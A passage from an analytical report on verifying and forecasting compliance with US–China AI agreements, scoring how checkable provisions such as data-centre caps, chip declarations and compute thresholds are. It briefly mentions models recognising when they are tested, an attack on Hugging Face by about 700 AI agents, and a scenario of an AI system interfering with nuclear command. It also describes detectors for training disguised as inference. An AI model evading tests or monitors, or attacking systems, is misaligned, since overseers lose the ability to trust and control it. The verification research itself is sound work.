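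These exits did not end the treaties, because the other members stayed. Britain would have gained nothing by leaving the CWC after the Salisbury poisoning, since it did not want chemical weapons. In a two-party treaty, the injured side can regain its freedom to build weapons by leaving, and its departure ends the agreement. Exposing a violation is therefore probably much more likely to end an agreement with two or three members than one with 190.

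Negotiators can lower *r* by providing penalties short of withdrawal. Egel and Vaynman cite the Iran deal's snapback, but its use in 2025 did not bring the inspectors back, so a penalty inside an agreement does not guarantee a return to compliance. Their other example, a joint commission for compliance disputes, has a better record, since Moscow eventually gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar after years of complaints in such a commission and elsewhere.

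### Studies of how long agreements last

Budlong's master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (2021), comes closest to a survival study of verification. Budlong took 29 arms control agreements that had entered into force, recorded whether each had verification and three other features, and classed those that lasted more than 24 years as long-lived. Seventeen had no verification. Budlong found the absence of verification "sufficient but not necessary" for a long life, meaning it belonged to one of several combinations of features associated with long-lived agreements.

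Budlong does not claim that verification shortens agreements, and the method could not show that it does. Budlong counts satellites and on-site inspections equally as verification. The long-lived agreements without verification include the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two voluntary groups of exporting countries whose members have little reason to leave. An agreement less than 24 years old cannot count as long-lived, even if no member ever leaves it.

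Budlong suggests a hazard model instead, which estimates the chance that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Young agreements can therefore contribute the years they have completed. The data are improving. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* project at Uppsala University tracks treaty withdrawals over time, and a team at its 2026 research event worked on a score for the intensity of verification. But exits are so rare that it would be hard, even with a good model, to separate the effect of verification from that of relations between the parties.

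A test of whether exposing violations ends treaties sooner would also have to allow for legal form. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* used survival analysis to compare American treaties, which need the Senate's consent, with executive agreements, which do not go through that procedure. The treaties lasted longer, apparently because winning consent is politically difficult and so signals commitment. The Iran deal was a political commitment that never went through this process, which may have contributed to its short life. But the United States also left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, which the Senate had approved.

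Research on ceasefires suggests that monitoring helps. Hazard models of peace after wars show that it lasts longer under stronger agreements, even after controlling for how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how powerful each side was. Peacekeepers, demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions all affect how long it lasts. The comparison with arms control is loose, because peacekeepers stand between the armies as well as observing them, and because ceasefire violations are often obvious to both sides. Monitors may therefore help mainly by establishing who fired first and calming false alarms, which would lower *f* more than it raised *d*.

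### Survival without compliance

When *d* is close to zero, the model's exit risk is also close to zero, however often states cheat. The BWC has lasted more than 50 years, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous illegal weapons programme for the first 17. The treaty's survival showed that members wanted the ban to continue, but not that they were complying with it.

A treaty's long survival can even be slight evidence of cheating. In the first example, the inspected treaty has a 79 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 94 per cent for the uninspected one. If all we know about one of these treaties is that it lasted 20 years, it is more likely to be the uninspected one, which has twice as many violations.

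Over a 20-year period, the inspected treaty would last 17.9 years on average and the uninspected one 19.4. Undetected violations would take up about two months of the inspected treaty's life and 21 months of the uninspected one's. The uninspected treaty would therefore last a year and a half longer, but with about 19 more months of undetected violations.

Not every exit is a failure. If one side is cheating, leaving ends an arrangement in which only the other side keeps to the limits. The possibility of exit may also help deter cheating. If governments promised to stay whatever they discovered, and had no other way to penalize cheating, *r* would fall to zero and *v* would probably rise.

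Reddie, another researcher whose results Budlong quotes, found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements without verification and in those with the strictest inspections. Agreements without verification may therefore last a long time while their members break the rules. The risk found under the strictest inspections could be due to better detection or to strict inspections being chosen for hard cases.

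The informal limits that Russia offered to keep after New START would raise the same difficulty. If both governments still claimed to respect those limits in 2036, outsiders would know that neither had renounced them, but without inspectors they would have little evidence of how many warheads each side had.

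## Scoring how well each AI commitment could be checked

An AI agreement would probably contain several promises, and outsiders could check some of them far more easily than others. For example, it might limit the size of data centres and require humans to stay in charge of weapons. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it cannot show whether a human decided to fire a missile. If outsiders would detect 90 per cent of oversized data centres and 10 per cent of breaches of the weapons promise, an average detection probability (*d*) of 50 per cent would be wrong for both. A forecaster therefore needs a separate base rate for each promise, taken from past promises that were about as easy to check.

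### A score for whole treaties

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) rates 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover are each weighted 1.5. The inspectors' independence and any provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

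| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| BWC | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements between Washington and Moscow score highest. Wan and colleagues attribute this to politics, because both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. Treaties on the more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions.

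The score measures what a treaty provides for on paper, not how many violations anybody would detect. The BWC, which has no inspectors, scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which allows inspections. The INF Treaty has a single score, although its inspection rights lasted only 13 of its 31 years. START I's score of 58.69 is not equivalent to a *d* of 0.59.

The centre's data are more useful for predicting who would do the inspecting. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 verification mechanisms by type of inspector. The parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 bilateral cases but in only 53 per cent of multilateral ones, with an international body inspecting in the rest. Such bodies run 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. A US–Chinese agreement would therefore probably resemble the INF Treaty, and a global one would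 look more like the CWC.

A global treaty might also offer less protection for outside monitoring. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report that all ten clauses in the data against interfering with national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, come from bilateral agreements. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections. They also expect recruitment to be difficult, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who cannot understand the work they inspect would lower *d*, however much access the treaty gave them.

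### Five questions for each promise

For AI, it makes more sense to score each promise separately, starting from what inspectors would have to find. Five questions cover most of what made past promises easy or hard to check:

1. Is the object physical and countable?
2. Can inspectors distinguish the banned use from permitted ones?
3. Can other states see a violation from outside?
4. Can inspectors check without learning important secrets?
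5. Would they discover a violation in time for others to respond?

Each yes scores 2 points, a partial yes 1 and a no 0, for a maximum of 10. The second and fourth questions roughly correspond to distinguishability and integration, the two properties that Vaynman and Volpe used to sort weapons. The ABM Treaty's rule on large radars would score 9, because Moscow could claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked satellites. The BWC's ban would score 0. These scores fit the historical record, but they are not an independent test of the method, because the questions come from the same cases.

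The scores below assume the technology of late 2026 and a data-centre cap that covers only very large sites.

| Provision | Countable | Distinguishable | Visible | Safe to check | In time | Total | Nearest past promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cap | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | SALT I silos, ABM radars (remotely monitored) |
| Chip declarations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | Nuclear safeguards (inspected) |
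| Compute threshold for training runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 150-kiloton test limit (remotely monitored before 1990) |
| Mandatory safety tests | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Tanker equipment rule (inspected) or BWC annual reports (uninspected) |
| Incident notification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | US–Chinese hacking hotline (uninspected) |
| Limits on algorithmic research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | BWC (uninspected) |
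| Human control of weapons decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | UN hacking norms (uninspected) |

How well a commitment can be checked depends a lot on its wording. Nobody could verify a promise to "develop AI responsibly", for example, but inspectors might be able to verify that a particular cluster had trained no models since June. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and point out that the available mechanisms vary in maturity.

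### Data centres and chips

Large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect the largest ones, mainly by their cooling equipment, while smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. Even a fairly large site might escape notice if a state tried hard to hide it. The cap loses a point on distinguishability because cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

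A cap on small sites would be much harder to check. Satellites would help little, so the visibility score would drop to 0. Inspectors would have to go inside and would find violations later, which would reduce the scores for secrecy and timing to 1 each. The total would fall from 9 to 5.

Inspectors would check chip declarations as they check declarations of nuclear material, by comparing a list with what they find. The declarations score 2 for distinguishability because an undeclared chip is a violation whatever it is used for. New chips are fairly easy to count because only a few companies can make them, but existing chips are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to their owners. It has located only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Many of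 the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary companies, but some could be in hidden stocks like those that Iraq and Syria left out of their declarations.

The most promising way to check a chip's location from a distance relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chip and that Nvidia is developing its own. They estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only for chips that are installed and online, and a capable state might be able to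 defeat it.

The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The bill is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. A treaty would also need servers that both governments trusted and a version of the tracking for Chinese chips.

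An older alternative is on-site inspection, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as established and highly effective, but too expensive for routine use. Inspections can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones that had already left. Inspectors should therefore read serial numbers and also test whether the equipment works.

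### Training runs

A compute threshold limits the number of calculations used to train a model. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The lowest comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. A cluster could break the lowest limit as quickly as one a thousand times larger could break the highest, so a stricter limit is harder to check.

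The threshold scores 0 for visibility because satellites cannot count calculations. Verification would depend on instruments in or near the data centre, and researchers made progress with these in 2026. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip, which fluctuates in patterns that depend on the task. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training from inference (running a finished model) and from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

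Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four different ways. They prepared the detector for disguises in general but not for the one under test. It still caught at least 99 per cent of the training in three of the four cases. This is encouraging, but the test used one chip in a laboratory, which is very different from a data centre run by a hostile government. If 3 per cent of permitted tasks looked like training, a site running 1,000 of them would also set off about 30 false alarms. Inspectors could use such a detector to decide where to look, but they should not count its alarms alone as violations.

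Other researchers are working on variations of the same idea. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) relies on readings that chips already collect, and its data include 59 training tasks disguised as something else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an H200 to check what an operator has declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers the power draw of a whole data centre, which would be the most useful for a treaty, but models it mathematically instead of measuring it.

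Inspectors could also check the work afterwards. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through. Inspectors could later select hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would check the data without showing them to the inspectors.

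If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the site handles. The device, which is still only a design, would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but it would not detect the work itself. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that trials of related methods have begun. Amodo, an engineering firm that develops such equipment, is building a pilot system on a rack of H200 chips to rerun declared work. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to break verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

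The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter inside every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most, including this one, are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A treaty signed in 2027 could therefore not rely on such counters until the 2030s.

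If the instruments worked across whole data centres and revealed little else, the threshold's scores for distinguishability, secrecy and timing could all rise to 2, bringing its total to 7, the same as for chip declarations. Until then, the closest precedent is the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from distant signals, and the United States probably wrongly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

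### Research, tests and incidents

Research limits would be much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, from whistleblower rewards to automated reviews of computer code. The main difficulty is that experiments can be small. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models needed only a handful of advanced chips, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which helped uncover the Soviet biological weapons programme, would have the best chance of finding a secret project.

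Timing gets one point because inspectors would have a later chance to catch violators. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a state would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. If inspectors reviewed the training code there, they might spot an unfamiliar method before anyone used it at scale. Researchers are also easier to monitor than ideas, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of them matter at the frontier. Monitoring them will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems are easy to copy and hard to find.

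Most researchers might still comply with a commitment that scores low. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, a few well-funded secret projects could account for most of the remaining effort.

Safety tests are easier to check because a missing report is obvious, though a careless or dishonest one may go unnoticed. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but not while its developer is using it internally. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. The United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace external verification. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, suggests keeping records that reveal tampering and using cryptography to prove what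 happened without exposing a model's weights or data.

The right precedent for a testing rule depends on who does the testing. If outside testers had to approve each release, the rule would resemble the equipment standards for oil tankers, which inspectors could check directly. It would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention's annual reports, which nobody verifies, if developers only reported on themselves.

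In September 2026 the United States proposed an incident notification system in which it and China would alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not explain how the system would work, according to Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A government would violate this commitment by failing to report an incident. Other countries would notice some incidents anyway, such as the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents. But to confirm that a government had reported everything, inspectors would need the internal logs of its companies and armed forces.

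The score for timing is 0 because a late warning may be useless. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving a government minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked. Direct lines between the US and China have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Still, both governments would often want to prevent a misunderstanding, so they might keep this promise without inspectors. They would be most tempted to stay silent when an incident exposed one of their secret operations.

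A promise of human control over weapons fails all five questions. The same drone can attack with or without human approval, and the difference may be in its software. To check, inspectors would have to see weapons code and military procedures, which are among governments' most closely guarded secrets. The first evidence of a violation might come from a battlefield. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. It is more optimistic about data centres, where it proposes special-purpose hardware and a jointly verified facility for checking sensitive data.

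### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley warns that better instruments can leave less room for an agreement, because the data used to detect forbidden training can also reveal other things. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might indicate how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

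The argument fits Coe and Vaynman's model. In the earlier example, a deal was possible only when *d* was between about 0.31, the least that would deter cheating, and 0.5, above which inspections exposed too many secrets. Suppose better analysis let the monitoring side learn more from the same data, so that any *d* above 0.3 exposed too many secrets. No deal would then be possible, even though the technology for catching violations had improved.

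Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody has shown that this would work for large computing clusters against a determined state. The INF Treaty is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because its neutron detectors identified missiles without revealing much about the warheads. This suggests that the warning applies more to instruments that collect detailed logs than to those that give a yes-or-no answer. But even a yes-or-no answer can reveal more when analysts combine it with satellite images and hiring records.

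Daley also wants both countries to test the instruments together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. If states reject a treaty's best instruments as too revealing, a forecaster should assume they won't be used when scoring the provision.

### How much the weights matter

The totals weight all five questions equally, which is hard to justify. A government worried about spying would give more weight to secrecy, and one that feared a sudden breakthrough would care most about timing. The next table triples the weight of one question at a time and rescales the totals to a maximum of 10.

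| Provision | Equal weights | Countable ×3 | Distinguishable ×3 | Visible ×3 | Safe to check ×3 | In time ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cap | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Chip declarations | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Compute threshold | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Safety tests | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Incident notification | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
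| Algorithmic research | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Human control of weapons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The data-centre cap ranks first or ties for first in every column. Chip declarations would overtake it only if distinguishability had more than three times the weight of each other question. The order in the middle depends more on the weights. Safety tests rank above the compute threshold when visibility has the most weight and below it when countability does. Research limits overtake incident notification when timing has triple weight.

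Adding up points also lets a high score on one question offset a fatal weakness on another. A stricter method would give each provision its lowest score on any of the five questions. The data-centre cap and chip declarations would then get 1, and everything else would get 0. Both methods put these two provisions ahead, so their lead is more reliable than the ranking among the rest. They would also stay ahead on total points if any single answer changed by one point, since chip declarations lead the next provisions by three.

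The totals are rankings, so a score of 4 does not mean that inspectors would catch 40 per cent of violations. They also leave out how much a state would gain by cheating. A data-centre cap could be easy to check and still fail if a government expected a decisive advantage from breaking it.

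## Forecasting compliance with agreements on AI compute and training

A forecaster can use the scores to match each AI provision with past promises that were about as easy to check. Getting from there to a probability takes five steps:

1. Fix the exact question: which party, which provision, by what date, and what evidence would settle it.
2. For each provision, choose the class of past agreements that outsiders could check about as well.
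3. Correct the observed violation rate (*q*) of that class for missed violations and false accusations, which gives a true rate (*v*).
4. Raise or lower *v* according to how much the new parties would gain by cheating, compared with the old ones.
5. Set the time horizon and turn the yearly rate into a probability for the whole period.

### Violation, discovery and exit

The question of whether a country would "keep" an AI agreement can mean whether it will violate the agreement, whether others will publicly establish a violation, or whether it will withdraw. The answers can differ for the same treaty. By 1985 the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for ten years, but nobody had proved it and the Soviets had not withdrawn. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was keeping within its limits.

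If a party has a chance *v* of violating the agreement each year, the chance of at least one violation over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *v*)^*T*. If others can discover a violation only in the year it happens, and do so with probability *d*, the chance of at least one discovered violation is 1 − (1 − *vd*)^*T*.

Whether a party leaves depends more on politics than on either number. The US–Russian treaties ended early at a rate of about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, an AI agreement would have an 18 per cent chance of losing a party within five years.

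### Two provisions over five years

Suppose an agreement requires each party to declare its large data centres. The closest reference class is nuclear safeguards, where documented violations cover 0.9 per cent of party-years. If 60 per cent of violating party-years have been documented, and none of the documented cases is false, the true rate is 1.5 per cent. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted a bomb, whereas the main parties to this agreement would all have large data centres and some reason to hide one. Doubling the rate to 3 per cent is therefore reasonable, though only a judgement. A value of 0.6 for *d* is plausible because satellites can detect the largest sites.

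The second provision limits research on new training methods, and its closest reference class is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Documented BWC violations cover 0.4 per cent of party-years, or 2 per cent if only a fifth of violations have been discovered. The rate for a research limit should be higher because its parties would already be doing the research when they signed. One of the two countries with large germ-weapons programmes in the late 1960s cheated, so multiplying the 2 per cent by five, to 10 per cent, is defensible. A small team of researchers is hard to find, so *d* is 0.1.

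| One party, five years | Data-centre declarations | Research limit |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in a given year, *v* | 3% | 10% |
| Discovery in the year of breach, *d* | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a violation | 14% | 41% |
| Chance of a discovered violation | 9% | 5% |

A violation of the research limit is three times as likely as a violation of the data-centre provision, but a discovered violation is only about half as likely. If an agreement contained both provisions and a party's conduct under each were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 49 per cent and the chance of at least one discovered violation would be 13 per cent. Most violations would concern research, although most of the discovered ones would concern data centres.

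The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Recorded" means that a violation is on the public record.

| Change | Declarations: violated | Declarations: recorded | Research: violated | Research: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 9% | 41% | 5% |
| Double *v* | 27% | 17% | 67% | 10% |
| Halve *v* | 7% | 4% | 23% | 2% |
| Halve *d* | 14% | 4% | 41% | 2% |
| Ten years instead of five | 26% | 17% | 65% | 10% |
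| Breaches continue, and others can discover them in later years | 14% | 12% | 41% | 11% |
| Accusations count, with a false-accusation rate (*f*) of 2% for declarations and 5% for research | 14% | 17% | 41% | 25% |

The probability that a party will cheat depends only on *v* and the time horizon. For discovered violations, halving *v* has practically the same effect as halving *d*, so the less certain of the two deserves more work. For the research limit, that is probably *d*. A value of 0.02 gives a 1 per cent chance of a discovered violation, and 0.4 gives 18 per cent. The last row has the largest effect on the research limit. If a forecasting question counts any government's accusation as a violation, the forecast for the research limit rises from 5 to 25 per cent, mostly because of accusations against parties that comply.

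The table's detection probability for declarations (*d* = 0.6) fits a huge undeclared building but is too high for a warehouse of undeclared chips. Inspectors and governments have confirmed hidden nuclear and chemical programmes at a rate of only about 9 per cent a year. Using that rate for *d* lowers the chance of a discovered violation from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The second is that the chance of a violation in any year is independent of what happened in earlier years. If violations typically last ten years and *v* is 3 per cent of party-years, a party starts a violation in only about 0.3 per cent of party-years. The five-year chance of a violation is then about 4 per cent instead of 14, including the chance that the party was already cheating when it signed. A forecaster who takes *v* from a count of party-years should find out how long the violations lasted.

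Removing the inspectors changes both inputs. Suppose that *v* for declarations doubles to 6 per cent, in line with the central estimate for uninspected promises, and *d* falls to 0.2. The chance of a violation then rises from 14 to 27 per cent, while the chance of a discovered violation falls from 9 to 6 per cent.

### Less time to respond each year

So far *v* has been the same in every year. A November 2026 model by the economist Gan gives a reason to doubt that *v* would stay constant during a pause in AI development. In the model, two rival countries stop improving their most advanced systems but keep adding chips. The later a government breaks the pause, the more computing power it has to do so and the less time its rival has to react.

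In Gan's main example, the weaker country starts six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. If the weaker country secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the original lead because the weaker country at first makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes. If it waits until month 12, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits until month 24, it needs 5.7, though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout.

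Gan then asks how much monitoring the two governments would need. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to answer. If others catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*. This is no more than 2.5 when *p* is at least 32 per cent. Monitoring that would produce *m* findings a month catches a cheat within *w* months with probability

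1 − e^(−*mw*),

so the required *m* rises as *w* shrinks. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint over a race.

| Month of the pause | Time to catch up, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

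The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. After that, enough monitoring is still technically possible, but it costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement ends at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

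The model's mechanism is more convincing than its dates. The payoffs come from the values that governments place on survival and strategic control, and Gan states that no evidence guides those values. Gan also assumes the cost of monitoring, the growth of computing power and the stronger country's 12-month window. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. The model has no false alarms. Its monitoring costs money but exposes no secrets, so it leaves out the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

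Gan's model also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the simulation, a weaker country that starts cheating on the first day and meets no response overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, after the scheduled end of the pause. If only the final level matters, the weaker country has little reason to cheat. The period in which the agreement works also depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than the scenario behind the model. With the scenario's risks, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, and the weaker country would know this.

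Still, the mechanism makes a constant yearly rate doubtful. If monitoring stays at the level just sufficient on the first day, the chance of catching a cheat in time falls from 32 per cent to 24 per cent at month 12 and 17 per cent at month 24. A standard of discovery within ten months would be strict enough on the first day but useless a year into the pause, when catching up takes less than nine months. The Cold War treaties probably had less of this problem, since a missile field did not become much quicker to build with every year of compliance.

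Suppose that the yearly chance of a violation is 1 per cent in the first two years, 3 per cent in the third and 5 per cent in the last two. The chance of at least one violation over the five years is 14 per cent, the same as with a constant yearly chance of 3 per cent. But after two years without a violation, the chance of one in the remaining three years is 12 per cent, compared with 9 per cent at the constant rate. A forecaster who took those two years as evidence of a low rate would lower the estimate just as the risk increased. Cheaper monitoring or a faster response could offset this trend, so the yearly chance may not rise in practice.

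The problem matters most for long pauses, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes in its Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Researchers must also work openly.

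A five-year pause is far longer than 18.9 or 31.8 months. The dates do not apply directly, because the pause in Gan's example starts earlier, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan also finds that a verified promise of equal safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because the promise makes restraint more valuable. A forecast for Plan A should use a separate rate for each year and assume that the last years are the riskiest, unless monitoring improves during the pause.

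### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has yet signed anything like Plan A. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed in principle to the American proposal for incident notification. They will set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council announced the same channel in almost the same words but kept the term "AI". Both texts also mention a dialogue on risks and benefits. The two sides also plan a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

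In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the channel as a way to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The announced terms do not define a serious incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither the channel nor the dialogue has any means of verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, rather than as arms control.

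The commitment on military AI is vaguer still. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the rule as covering "any military decisions" by AI at one point and a "major military operation" at another, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No joint text seems to be public, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule will work. Lonergan writes that the Chinese account of the September summit affirms that AI must stay under human control. In 2024 the two countries agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

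Both commitments belong in the uninspected class, and the closest precedent is the 2015 pledge against commercial hacking, which China probably broke within about three years. That is one violation in six party-years, or 17 per cent, though a single case could easily mislead. Governments will often want to send a warning to prevent a misunderstanding, so a lower *v* of 10 per cent is reasonable for the incident channel. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the two governments conceals a serious incident within five years is 65 per cent. With a *d* of 0.1, the chance that others establish the concealment in that period is 10 per cent.

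These numbers apply only if someone has defined a serious incident. Until someone does, a better forecasting question is whether the two governments will have tested or used the channel by a given date. Either government could also abandon the channel without saying so, by not answering. A five-year horizon includes at least one change of American president, which adds to that risk.

The forecast for the military commitment depends almost entirely on its wording. The broad version might already cover automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles, in which case both countries could be in breach from the start. Under the narrow version, *v* might be 1 per cent, because neither government has much reason to let a machine launch a major operation on its own. The chance of a violation by either party within five years would still be about 10 per cent. With a *d* of 0.05, the chance that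 a violation occurs and is discovered is only about half of one per cent. The absence of any known violation by 2031 would therefore be almost no evidence that both sides had complied.

### Higher stakes and scarce chips

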